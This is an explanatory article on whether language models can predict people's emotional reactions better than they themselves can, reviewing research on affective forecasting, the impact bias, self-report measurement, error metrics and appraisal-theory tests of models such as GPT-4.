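# Can language models predict human emotional reactions better than people themselves?

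## What would it mean to predict a feeling better than the person who has it?

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how a future event will make one feel. People do it when they consider a holiday, a job offer or a medical treatment. The best-known finding about these forecasts is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Large language models can also estimate how someone will react to an event from a sentence or two about it, and on some tests their estimates match or beat those of human judges. A model might therefore predict a person's feelings better than the person can, depending on what counts as the feeling and whose predictions the model's are compared with.

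### Four numbers for one exam

Exams are convenient for studying such predictions because the date is fixed and the result is recorded. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) followed 181 students at the University of California, Irvine, through a psychology midterm. Two weeks before the exam, the students wrote down the grade they expected. They then rated, from 1 (not at all happy) to 9 (very happy), how happy they would feel in general during the week after learning that they had received a lower grade than expected. In the end, 77% did receive a lower grade. Two to seven days after the grades came out, they rated how happy they were feeling "these days".

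The 72 disappointed students who had answered the standard version of the questionnaire forecast an average happiness of 4.42 and later reported an average of 6.36. The first number is an affective forecast, a person's own prediction of how they will feel. The second is experienced emotion, what people report feeling during or just after the event. A third could come from a roommate who knew how much the exam mattered and guessed how happy the student would be, which psychologists would call an observer judgement. The fourth is a model's prediction.

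A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To get a rating, a researcher types in a description of the event, a question and a scale, and takes the number in the reply as the model's prediction.

That number may resemble one of the other three much more than the rest, so it may not be a good substitute for all of them. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated feelings about gaining and losing money. Their ratings were systematic but departed from the human pattern in places, and the paper concludes that in those places they are unreliable proxies for people's predictions of their own feelings. One possible explanation it considers is that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones, even though bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. A model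 that learned the value of outcomes from how people talk about them could pick up this positive skew. The paper says this explanation still needs to be checked against the models' training text.

### Better than whom?

Suppose a student predicts that they will rate their feeling a 4, a friend guesses 3, a model outputs 3.5, and the student's actual rating is 4. The model was more accurate than the friend but less accurate than the student. Published claims that models are "better than people" at emotion mostly involve comparisons with people like the friend, or with people even less close to the person having the feeling.

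Research on empathic accuracy tests how well observers can tell what someone else is feeling. *Stable Across Time and Targets?* describes a method in which people watch a recording of someone telling a story from their own life and estimate, moment by moment, how positive or negative the storyteller feels. Their estimates are judged against the storyteller's own ratings of the same recording. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* scores accuracy in two ways. One is the second-by-second correlation between the observer's ratings and the storyteller's. The other adds up the differences between their ratings of 12 named emotions, with a smaller total earning a higher score. A model that outscored the observers on either measure would be better than they are at reading someone else's feelings. This would not show that it predicts feelings better than the person who has them, because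 the storyteller in such a study makes no forecast.

A model can also be better than the average test taker. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard emotional intelligence tests to six models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with a human average of 56% in the studies that first validated the tests. "Correct" here means agreement with a scoring key, and a person can disagree with the key but still be excellent at predicting how they will feel over the coming week.

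Only a comparison with the person's own forecast answers the question in the title. It needs three numbers about the same person and the same event: the person's forecast, their later report, and a model's prediction made without knowing how things turned out. The model predicts better if its predictions are closer to the reports than the forecasts are. This test is harder for the model than the other two in one respect, because the student has private information (how much the grade matters, what else is happening that week) that may never reach the model. It could be easier in another respect, because people's forecasts may err in a consistent direction, and a model with less information but no such bias might still be more accurate.

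### What the ratings are ratings of

The students in the exam study rated their happiness, which is one of several ways to describe a feeling. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) describes two approaches. In the discrete approach, researchers ask about named emotions such as fear, pride or regret, each with its own intensity scale. In the dimensional approach, they place every feeling on two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Fear and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Most of the recent forecasting studies that Patel and Urry reviewed mix the two approaches by collecting ratings of named emotions and then averaging them into one score for positive feeling and another for negative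 feeling.

Whether people seem to forecast their feelings well can depend on whether researchers measure named emotions, valence or arousal. In one study that Patel and Urry review, participants forecast how they would feel about running a race. They overestimated their nervousness, frustration and arousal, and underestimated their confidence and pride. Their forecasts of valence showed no significant error, so a researcher who measured only valence would have called them good forecasters. Patel and Urry caution that nobody yet knows whether people generally forecast named emotions more or less accurately than valence and arousal.

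Computer scientists who label emotion in text have inherited the same options. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) gives the examples of "His voice soothes me", which might be rated 4 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 out of 5 for arousal, and "I love philosophy", which might be labelled happiness. Some labelling schemes also score how the person evaluates the event, such as whether it was sudden or under their control. This idea comes from appraisal theories, which trace emotions to such evaluations.

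Feelings vary in frequency and duration as well as intensity. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, Carlson, Levine and Lench (2023) asked 178 medical students to forecast all three for an evening in the week after learning where they would do their hospital training. The students later reported on such an evening using the same scales. They had forecast intensity more accurately than frequency or duration. Valence, or whether an event will feel good or bad, seems even easier to predict. People do so very accurately, according to *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing. A model that correctly labels a failed exam as unpleasant is therefore doing something people already rarely get wrong.

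### Why the person's own report is the standard

Each of these comparisons needs a right answer, and nearly all of the research uses the person's own report. Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, give two reasons for relying on self-reports. The first is that no physiological or behavioural indicator distinguishes the kinds and strengths of emotion as finely as self-reports do. The second, more philosophical reason is that whether someone is sad, and how sad, depends above all on their experience, which only they can access directly. Even researchers who build physiological measures of emotion rely on self-reports to check them.

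Reisenzein and Junge also acknowledge that the usual rating scale has only a few steps and picks up a good deal of random error. Answers also shift with the context and with habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale, so two people who both circle 6 may not feel equally happy. Random error matters especially when comparing forecasters, because it sets a reliability ceiling. If a student's report might have been a 5 or a 7 on another try, no forecaster, human or machine, can predict it exactly every time.

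Researchers try to measure feelings as they happen by sending short surveys to people's phones at unpredictable moments of the day. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, consider the method valuable but doubt that it removes every problem. When they telephoned participants during a typical day and asked what period their ratings referred to, 68% of those with minimal training said the moment just before the call, compared with 98% of those with fuller training. People may also rate a feeling against a private standard. In a laboratory experiment that Stone and colleagues describe, some groups received more painful pressure than others, yet the groups' average pain ratings did not differ, because participants had rated each stimulus relative to the range of pressures they had received.

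Reports made afterwards also depend on memory. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults how they felt nine times a day for a week. Each evening, they also asked how participants had felt that day and how they expected to feel the next. On a scale from 0 to 100, negative feeling averaged 23.7 in the momentary reports and 29.5 in the evening recollections of the same days. The forecasts also averaged 29.5. On average, the forecasts were therefore almost exactly right judged by the evening reports, but nearly six points too gloomy judged by the momentary ones. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections agree because both draw on memory. If so, tests of language models could mislead, because people write about many of their feelings afterwards, and a model that learns from this writing could match remembered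 feelings better than momentary ones.

The two kinds of report are closely related. In the data from *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, people's recollections of a whole week correlated with the average of their momentary reports at .85 for negative feeling and .91 for positive feeling. Recollections are therefore a fairly good guide to who had a worse week than others. They are less reliable about how strong the feelings were, and they can be distorted when people know the outcome.

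Two studies of exam anxiety found this last effect, but in opposite directions. *Remembering the Silver Lining* (Levine, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Safer, Levine and Drapalski in which students rated their anxiety just before a midterm and tried to recall it a week later. Compared with students who did not yet have their grades, those who had learned that they did well underestimated how anxious they had been, and those who had learned that they did badly overestimated it. The proposed explanation is that people reconstruct a faded feeling from what they now think of the event. In *Memory bias in the recall of pre-exam anxiety*, Dewhurst and Marlborough (2003) found that students who beat their target grade overestimated their earlier anxiety, while those who missed it underestimated theirs. The researchers attributed this to a wish to look good in one's own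 eyes. Because the direction of the distortion is in dispute, researchers cannot simply subtract it from recalled feelings.

### Error, bias and correlation

Once there is a forecast and a report, there remains the arithmetic of comparing them, and three common measures can give three different impressions.

Error is the distance between prediction and report, in either direction. Bias is the average of prediction minus report, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If two students each forecast a 3, and one later reports a 1 and the other a 5, the average error is 2 points and the bias is zero. Correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher reports, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores the overall level of the predictions, so three students who forecast 2, 4 and 6 and report 4, 6 and 8 have a perfect correlation, even though each forecast was 2 points too low.

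Moeck and colleagues use a similar case to separate absolute from relative accuracy. Someone whose positive feeling is usually 50 out of 100 forecasts 80 for tomorrow and then experiences 60. The forecast was 20 points too high, but it correctly predicted a better day than usual.

These measures can describe a group or a person, and the exam study shows that the results can be very different. Some of the students also forecast how happy they would be about the grade itself, rather than in general. Those who then did worse than expected had forecast 4.34 on average and reported 4.04, so as a group they were nearly right. But across all 87 students who answered this question, the correlation between forecast and report was only .31, so the forecasts accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how the students felt. Part of the reason, as Levine and colleagues point out, is that the students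 gave a single forecast for any grade "lower than expected", which covered both a slight disappointment and an outright fail.

A model that predicted 4 for every student with a disappointing grade would have missed the group's average by 0.04 of a point, compared with 0.30 for the students' own forecasts. By that measure, it would have predicted their feelings better than they did, but it could not have distinguished a student who was very upset from one who barely cared. Matching the average reaction of many people (group-level accuracy) is therefore weak evidence that a model can match the reaction of one person (individual-level accuracy).

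A high correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings can show that the model distinguishes upsetting pictures from soothing ones, as most viewers would. It does not show whether the model can distinguish one viewer's reaction from another's to the same picture. For example, *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* reports correlations with human ratings of .87 for valence and .72 for arousal when GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rated a set of pictures. Similarly, Suominen (2026), in *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, compared the same model's ratings with those of 519 people, who had reported 48 emotions and other qualities of feeling in response to videos and images.

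Predicting the average reaction is enough for some purposes. A university deciding when to release grades might only need to know how students in general will take them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologist Samuel Gosling gives a case where the average is little help. An HIV clinic has learned that its clients are generally less upset by a positive result than they had expected to be, but to assign counsellors it needs to know in advance which clients will take the news worst.

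## How wrong are people about their own future feelings?

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert led much of the early research on the impact bias. A university housing lottery gave them and their colleague Elizabeth Dunn an unusually clean test because it assigned students to dormitories at random. Students forecast how happy they would be in desirable and undesirable dormitories. According to Crawford and Marsh's (2023) summary in *Time heals all wounds?*, over the next two years students in the desirable dormitories were less happy than they had forecast, and students in the undesirable ones were less unhappy. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that accompanied their exam study, Levine and colleagues put the gap at about 1.0 standard deviations in both of the studies that Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert reported. A standard deviation measures how widely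 people's answers spread around the average, and by convention a gap of 0.8 is large.

Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues also questioned people who had just voted for a state governor. The voters rated how happy they were in general and predicted how happy they would be a month later if their candidate won or lost. A month later, voters whose candidate had won were about as happy as they had predicted, but those whose candidate had lost were much less unhappy than they had predicted.

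Gilbert, Wilson and others published some of the best-known results in a 1998 paper on relationship breakups, elections and decisions about tenure (a permanent academic post). The gaps in its six studies ranged from a slight underestimate (−0.10) to a large overestimate (1.06). Across all 84 studies in the meta-analysis, with 9,870 participants, the average was an overestimate of 0.55.

### Why forecasts overshoot

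*Affective Forecasting: Knowing What to Want* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) proposed two main causes of these errors. The first, focalism, is the tendency to concentrate on the coming event and neglect whatever else will be on one's mind. College football fans, for example, overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, and this was associated with overestimating how much they would think about the game. When researchers had fans list in detail how they would spend the following days (going to class, eating, seeing friends), their forecasts became more moderate but were still too extreme.

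The other cause is immune neglect, a failure to foresee one's own coping. People reinterpret bad news in ways that make it hurt less, mostly without noticing. Wilson and Gilbert call this capacity the psychological immune system. Someone who does not know they have it will expect to feel bad for longer than they actually do.

The governor's election seems to fit immune neglect better than focalism, since focalism should distort winners' and losers' forecasts alike. But at least part of the difference between winners and losers could come from the scale. Most people rate their general happiness above the middle, so a forecast of misery is further from their usual state than a forecast of joy and can be wrong by more.

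How quickly feelings fade is more direct evidence about coping. Crawford and Marsh describe a study in which people forecast how they would feel after passing or failing a driving test. They expected their feelings to fade slowly and in a straight line, but the feelings faded much faster and along a curve. Practice does not seem to help. In another study, people who had failed a driving test before forecast their feelings no more accurately than those who had not.

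Crawford and Marsh asked participants to read about events such as a breakup, a failed test or a new job, and to estimate how the feelings would change over a week, a month and a year. The participants expected pleasant feelings to fade more in the short term and unpleasant ones to fade more in the long term. But diary studies have found that unpleasant feelings fade faster from the start, and that the difference is detectable within about 12 hours.

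### Did the researchers ask the same question twice?

Levine and colleagues accept that focalism exists, but they argue that the usual procedure exaggerates the impact bias. In the standard version of their exam questionnaire, which followed this procedure, students forecast how happy they would be in general after a disappointing grade, and later rated their general happiness in answer to a question that did not mention the grade. Both questions are about general happiness, but a student who has just imagined a bad grade may take the first one to be about the grade. If so, the researchers are comparing a forecast of feelings about the grade with a report of general happiness.

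Misreading the question is different from focalism, in which a student understands that the question is about her whole week but wrongly expects her grade to dominate it. A student who misreads the question may have no mistaken expectation at all.

To separate the two, Levine and colleagues varied the wording of their questions before and after the 2008 US presidential election. They analysed answers from 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters forecast an average happiness of 7.43 if he won when asked about their feelings in general, and 7.50 when asked about his victory. McCain's supporters forecast 3.01 and 3.06 for an Obama win. The wording of the forecasting question made almost no difference, as one would expect if students took both versions to be about the election.

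The size of the forecasting error depended heavily on the wording of the later question. One to three days after Obama won, students who reported their happiness in general showed the usual bias, with gaps between forecast and report of 0.48 standard deviations for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's. Among those who reported their happiness about the result, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had forecast, and McCain's supporters showed no significant error. The correlation between forecast and report was .30 for the general question and .89 for the specific one. The .89 is high partly because it pools two groups that were bound to feel very differently, and anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could have predicted part of that difference.

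In a follow-up, 99 students answered the general forecasting question and then said how they had understood it. Depending on how the researchers phrased the options, 75% or 81% had taken it to be about the election. In the exam study, the researchers tried to prevent this misreading by asking some students, before the general question, to forecast how they would feel about the grade itself and to say whether it would affect their overall mood. Students who then got a disappointing grade had overestimated its effect on their happiness by an average of 0.63 points if they were asked these questions first, and 1.94 points if they were not. The added questions therefore removed about two thirds of the bias.

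The meta-analysis showed a similar pattern. The bias was large (0.80) when researchers asked people about their general feelings after a delay. When researchers asked immediately after the event, while people were presumably still thinking about it, the bias was small for general feelings (0.16) and close to zero for feelings about the event (−0.01). The evidence is weakest for feelings about the event after a delay. Few studies had asked about these, and the estimate of 0.37 was uncertain enough to be compatible with no bias or a large one.

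Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies by a faulty scheme and miscoded some of them. They also objected that it averaged together experimental conditions designed to produce opposite effects, which could hide a real bias. Levine's group answered that the pattern remained after they made the exclusions and recodings Wilson and Gilbert had recommended.

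Experiments that change only the question are better evidence here than pooled studies that differ in many other ways, and they support Levine's side on intensity. But they don't show that people can predict everything about their emotional lives. Asking "How happy are you about the result?" brings the result to mind, and someone may think about it for only a few minutes a day. Levine and colleagues cite a diary study around the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, participants' day-to-day feelings were no worse than before, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks.

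In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), Lench, Levine and colleagues asked people separately how intense a feeling would be, how often they would have it, and how the event would affect their overall mood. Their largest study followed 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election, all of whom thought one candidate's victory would be good and the other's bad. On average, they overestimated the intensity of their feelings about Donald Trump's victory by only 0.04 of a point on a nine-point scale. But they overestimated the share of the day they would have those feelings by about 14 percentage points, and the share they would spend in the corresponding mood by about 12. The error about mood roughly doubled between the week of the election and three weeks later, as we would expect if people don't foresee how they will adjust.

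In three further experiments by Lench and colleagues, changing how important an event seemed produced errors about intensity, and changing how often people thought about it produced errors about frequency. Focalism therefore still explains one kind of error, but not all of them.

### Forecasts that hold up, and some that are too low

Researchers outside Levine's group have also found accurate intensity forecasts. *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* (Doré, Meksin and colleagues, 2016) analysed surveys that 202 American adults completed in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. Each time, participants rated their current sadness, fear and anger about the attacks from 1 to 5 and forecast their ratings for about the time of the next survey. Average forecasts were 0.13 points too low over one year and 0.16 points too high over seven, with no reliable error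 over two. In 2001, participants reported similar levels of fear and anger but correctly forecast that they would feel more anger than fear a year later.

These people had an advantage over a student waiting for a grade because the event had already happened, so they could start from how they felt about it. Doré and colleagues found that current and remembered feelings accounted for some but not all of the link between forecasts and later reports. The sample was also unusually persistent, because only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who completed the first survey completed all four surveys.

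For more personal events, Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to choose something that was almost certain to happen to them in four weeks, such as buying a home or giving relatives bad medical news. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), they forecast an average of 6.99 and reported an average of 7.49 within eight hours of the event. Christophe and Hansenne call this underestimation, and found more of it for negative events. But a higher rating than forecast means that an unpleasant event felt less unpleasant than expected, which fits the impact bias. Only the results for pleasant events, which felt more pleasant than expected, contradict it.

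People can also underestimate a feeling because they cannot yet perceive what will cause it. Lench and colleagues cite experiments in which participants underestimated how much they would react to experiences with strong sensory cues, such as the smell of baking cookies, and how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger.

It is less clear whether bigger events produce bigger errors. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?*, Moeck and colleagues found smaller errors for ordinary days and everyday unpleasant events than earlier studies had found for major ones. But Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, pooled studies of how well people forecast their happiness and found that they did no worse for life-changing experiences, such as serious illness, than for other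 events. They were testing the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that nobody can imagine what a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, will be like. The two findings are compatible because Mathony and Messerli's other events included football games, which can matter intensely to fans for a short time even though they rarely change lives.

### The elections of 2020 and 2024

Some voters underestimate how strongly they will react to an election. PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* describes a study in which people generally overestimated how intensely they would feel after the election. But Trump supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more intensely than they had anticipated, so a correction that scaled down every forecast would have made theirs less accurate.

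*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined how accurately people forecast their emotional reactions to the result and changes in their more lasting views of themselves and the world. For example, someone might foresee that they would be disappointed on election night but not that they would trust other people less by the spring.

Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed equal numbers of Democratic and Republican supporters seven times, from three weeks before the election to 16 weeks after it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* that Democrats' well-being, optimism, sense of control and trust in institutions fell after the election, and their cynicism rose. Republicans changed in the opposite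 direction. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether losing an election affects well-being much. To the extent that these changes lasted, a Democrat who predicted a gloomy winter may have been more accurate than one who had read about the impact bias and expected to recover within weeks.

### Forecasting for someone else

People seem to exaggerate even more when they forecast another person's feelings. Crawford and Marsh describe an experiment by the psychologist Eric Igou in which students imagined getting a good or a bad grade. They thought the bad feelings after a failure would last longer for another student than for themselves, but expected no such difference in the good feelings after a success. Igou attributes this to people knowing more about their own ways of coping than about anyone else's, and he found a smaller bias when people made forecasts for someone they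 knew well.

Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, gives an example she heard from a drug company representative. Kidney cancer patients reportedly preferred 30 days of continuous treatment to three ten-day courses with long breaks between them, because they wanted to get the suffering over with. Their doctors thought it inhumane to give them no breaks. The representative was promoting the continuous treatment, so the story is only an illustration of how a well-meant forecast of someone else's feelings could lead to the wrong choice.

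Barkan's own experiments tested the difference with gambles. Participants planned whether to accept a second gamble after winning or losing the first, then decided again once they knew the result. When deciding for themselves, they became more cautious than planned after a win and more willing to take risks after a loss. In the first experiment, they shifted in the opposite direction when deciding for a close friend. Barkan infers that people imagine gains and losses as more intense for others than for themselves, and imagine the impact of each further gain or loss shrinking less for others. This is indirect evidence about feelings because she measured choices of gambles, not ratings of emotion.

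Igou's experiment is more relevant, but it compared two sets of expectations without checking them against later reports. It is therefore only an inference that people make larger errors when forecasting for others. People already expect their own bad feelings to last too long, so if others recover about as quickly as they do, an even longer forecast for others must be further from the truth. This is plausible, but a direct test would need forecasts and later reports from the same people, along with an observer's forecast for each of them.

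### How large an error would a model have to beat?

How wrong people are depends on what they are forecasting. Lench and colleagues also followed 643 students through a midterm exam and compared their forecasts with how they reported feeling two days after learning their grades. The figures below are for unhappiness among students who did worse than expected and happiness among the rest, on scales from 1 to 9. The last column shows the root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions and gives extra weight to large ones. It combines the average error with the spread of individual errors by squaring both, adding them and taking the square root.

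| What students forecast | Average overestimate | Spread of errors (standard deviation) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.97 |
| How often they would feel that way about the grade | 1.16 | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| Effect of the grade on overall mood | 0.55 | 2.16 | 2.23 |
| Intensity of feelings about the grade | 0.36 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

For feelings in general, much of the error is easy to remove. Making every forecast two points less extreme, without using any information about the students, would reduce the root-mean-square error by about a quarter, from 2.97 to 2.18. A language model could beat these forecasts just by predicting milder reactions than people do, and part of its advantage would arise because the students misread the question.

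The same correction barely improves students' forecasts of how intensely they will feel about the grade. Subtracting the average overestimate of 0.36 would reduce the error from 2.30 to 2.27, because nearly all of the error comes from some students forecasting too high and others too low. In the 2016 election study, the average error in intensity was practically zero, but individual errors had a standard deviation of 1.78 points.

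People's forecasts also correlate weakly with the emotions they later report. Levine and colleagues cite Mathieu and Gosling's meta-analysis of 16 studies, in which the average correlation between forecast and experienced emotion was .28. Forecasts therefore accounted for about 8% of the differences between people's later reports. A model could account for more, but the reliability ceiling limits how much more.

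## Do model predictions follow the patterns of appraisal theory?

A model would have to distinguish between people who face the same event to improve much on students' forecasts of how strongly they will feel about a grade. Appraisal theory is a family of theories that trace emotions to a person's evaluations of an event, which could explain why people react differently to the same one. A model whose predictions follow the patterns these theories describe may be able to predict reactions to events unlike any in its training text. A model that had only learned which emotion words usually accompany which events would be less useful for an unusual person or situation.

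### One quiz, two emotions

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for example that it is unpleasant, unfair or beyond their control. According to appraisal theory, a person appraises an event on several dimensions, and the pattern of appraisals produces a particular emotion. The strength of the emotion depends on further appraisals, such as how much the event matters to the person and how unexpected it was.

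Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, quote a story about a student who studied hard for a quiz but could not answer half the questions. Her section leader had forgotten to assign several of the readings that the quiz covered, and refused to raise her grade. Suppose this happened to two students, who appraised it as follows.

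| Appraisal | Student who becomes angry | Student who becomes sad |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | The result is unpleasant | The result is unpleasant |
| Responsibility | The section leader caused it | It was bad luck |
| Control | She can take it to the professor | Nothing she does will change it |
| Certainty | She knows her grade | She knows her grade |
| Fairness | The section leader treated her unfairly | Nobody wronged her |

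Both students find the result unpleasant, so pleasantness cannot explain why one is angry and the other sad. The difference comes from responsibility, control and fairness. In Tak and Gratch's summary of the theory, people become angry when an event frustrates their goals and they perceive some control, and sad when they feel powerless. Both students know their grades, so certainty does not distinguish them from each other, but it does distinguish them from a classmate who is still waiting for her grade and fears what it will be.

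The theory concerns what the students believe, which may be wrong. A student who believes her professor can change a quiz grade can be angry even if the professor has no such power. If her appeal fails, she may decide the grade is beyond her control, and her anger may turn into sadness.

### How well the theory holds in people

In one of the best-known studies of these patterns, Smith and Ellsworth (1985) asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and answer questions about each experience. The emotions differed systematically on six dimensions: how pleasant the situation was, how certain people were about it, how much effort they expected to make, how much attention they paid, whether they or someone else was responsible, and how much circumstances controlled what happened.

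Other researchers have proposed many more dimensions, often with different names for similar ideas. Yeo and Ong (2024) pooled the research in a meta-analysis, *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*. According to Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, the meta-analysis identified 47 appraisal dimensions and related them to 63 emotions and similar states. Earlier theories had mostly predicted only the direction of a link, for example that blaming someone else goes with anger. A meta-analysis can also estimate how strong the link is.

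These estimates hold up fairly well in new data. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026), 72 people in the United States rated everyday scenarios on 17 appraisals. Their ratings largely matched the meta-analysis in the direction and relative strength of the links. But the researchers told participants which emotion to imagine feeling in each scenario, so the ratings show what people associate with an emotion, which may not be what produces it.

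The same doubt applies to much of the evidence, because people who rate a remembered or imagined event may be describing how the emotion came about or expressing a shared belief about what makes people angry or sad. Tak and Gratch describe a long-running dispute over whether appraisal theory captures the mechanism of emotion, the folk psychology that observers use to interpret other people, or both. Language models learn from text, which is full of people explaining feelings to one another. A model could therefore reproduce every pattern in the theory by learning the folk psychology, even if people's feelings often depart from it.

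### Can models tell how someone appraises an event?

Tak and Gratch tested GPT-4 on 200 vignettes from a 2015 study by Skerry and Saxe. Each vignette describes in two or three sentences something that happens to a character, without mentioning her reaction. Skerry and Saxe wrote each one to suggest one of 20 emotions, and had people rate the vignettes on 38 appraisals and eight emotion scales. GPT-4 answered the same questions eight times for each vignette.

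Tak and Gratch then compared GPT-4's average rating of each vignette with the average human rating, focusing on the ten appraisals that best distinguished the emotions. The correlations were .95 for pleasantness, .91 for the effect on the character's self-esteem, .89 for whether she had caused the event, .88 for whether she had expected it and .84 for whether it involved risk. The correlation was lower (.76) for whether a person or an outside force such as chance was the cause, and lowest (.53) for whether the event had already happened, which the human raters also seem to have disagreed about.

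GPT-4 did about as well on the emotions themselves, with correlations of .97 for happiness, .94 for sadness, .89 for anger and .85 for arousal. It did worse on surprise, at .67, because it expected characters to be more surprised than people expected them to be. All of these figures measure group-level accuracy, since they compare average ratings across very different stories.

Tak and Gratch used a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to identify the intended emotion from the ten appraisal ratings. It was right 45.8% of the time with people's ratings and 94.5% of the time with GPT-4's, when chance would be 5%. With the full set of appraisals, its accuracy rose to 56.6% for people's ratings and 99.7% for GPT-4's.

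This does not mean that GPT-4 understood the stories twice as well as people did, because the human ratings came from many people, who read the stories and used the scales differently. GPT-4's eight answers came from what Tak and Gratch call essentially a single rater with some random noise. Averaging several people's ratings before classifying them would have made the comparison fairer. And if GPT-4's repeated ratings of a story appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising the story.

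The answer counted as correct was the emotion Skerry and Saxe intended. People who read the vignettes and chose the emotion directly agreed with it 65% of the time. Some of the other answers may have been careless, but others may have been reasonable judgments of how the character would feel. Tak and Gratch suggest that GPT-4 may do especially well on stereotypical situations like these, as opposed to the unusual and specific events that people describe from their own lives.

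They also had a program group the vignettes by how similar their ratings were, without giving it the intended emotions. It found 20 groups in GPT-4's ratings and only 12 in people's. So GPT-4's ratings separated the vignettes more sharply than people's did, but the 20 groups did not necessarily match the 20 intended emotions.

### Do the appraisals go with the right emotions?

A model could rate appraisals well and emotions well without the two fitting together as the theory predicts. Tak and Gratch checked the fit with regression, a method that estimates a weight for each appraisal. The weight is how much the appraisal adds to the prediction of an emotion when the other appraisals stay the same. A positive weight means the emotion gets stronger as the appraisal rating rises, and a negative weight means it gets weaker. These are some of the weights they found.

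| Emotion | Appraisal | Weight in people's ratings | Weight in GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | A person caused the event, not an outside force | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Sadness | A person caused the event, not an outside force | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Sadness | The event had long-term consequences | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Fear | The situation involved risk | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Surprise | The character expected the event | −0.50 | −0.46 |
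| Arousal | The character was under pressure | 0.24 | No significant effect |

The weights for anger and sadness fit the quiz example. When a person was to blame for an event, both GPT-4 and the human raters expected the character to be angrier and less sad than when a similar event happened by chance. GPT-4 matched people less closely on arousal, where the ten appraisals accounted for 60% of the variation in people's ratings and 41% of the variation in GPT-4's. For happiness, the figures were 94% for people and 92% for GPT-4.

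A newer study of models and appraisal, by Thejll-Madsen, Yongsatianchot and Marsella, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* in 2026. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites it as evidence that models reproduce the relations between appraisals and emotions that the theory predicts, and also reports its own tests of much newer models than GPT-4, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. These models, too, organised emotions along broadly the same lines as people. The agreement extends to models' internal processing, since Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* that changing a model's internal representation of an appraisal shifts the emotion it infers in the expected direction.

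Models did less well in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, where Yeo and Jaidka used texts that leave the reader to infer the emotion from context. The models were poor at linking outcomes and appraisals to specific emotions. Models may therefore broadly agree with people about which events are sad or frightening but still misjudge which of several unpleasant emotions a particular person feels.

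### What it means to beat the average person

Gandhi and colleagues tested the links in both directions. In one of their stories, Amy is applying to two colleges. The researchers varied which college accepts her, which one she wants, and whether she thinks she can influence the decision. They then asked either how she feels or, after revealing her emotion, about one of the other facts. Twenty such stories yielded 1,280 questions, half of which came with a picture of the character's facial expression. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 answered the questions, as did 567 people, with about 20 people per question.

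Before collecting any answers, the researchers used appraisal theory to assign an emotion to each version of a story. For example, when Amy is rejected by the college she wants, she should be frustrated if she thought she could influence the decision and disappointed if she thought it was mostly random. People often disagreed with these assignments. In the stories that varied how safe and how expected an outcome was, the theory's emotion matched the most popular human answer 41% of the time, while individual participants agreed with the majority of the other participants 69% of the time.

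This is weak evidence against appraisal theory, because two appraisals and four emotion words are a very simplified version of it. But it means a model cannot always agree with both the theory and the public. Gandhi and colleagues chose to score the models against the most common human answer, called the modal judgement.

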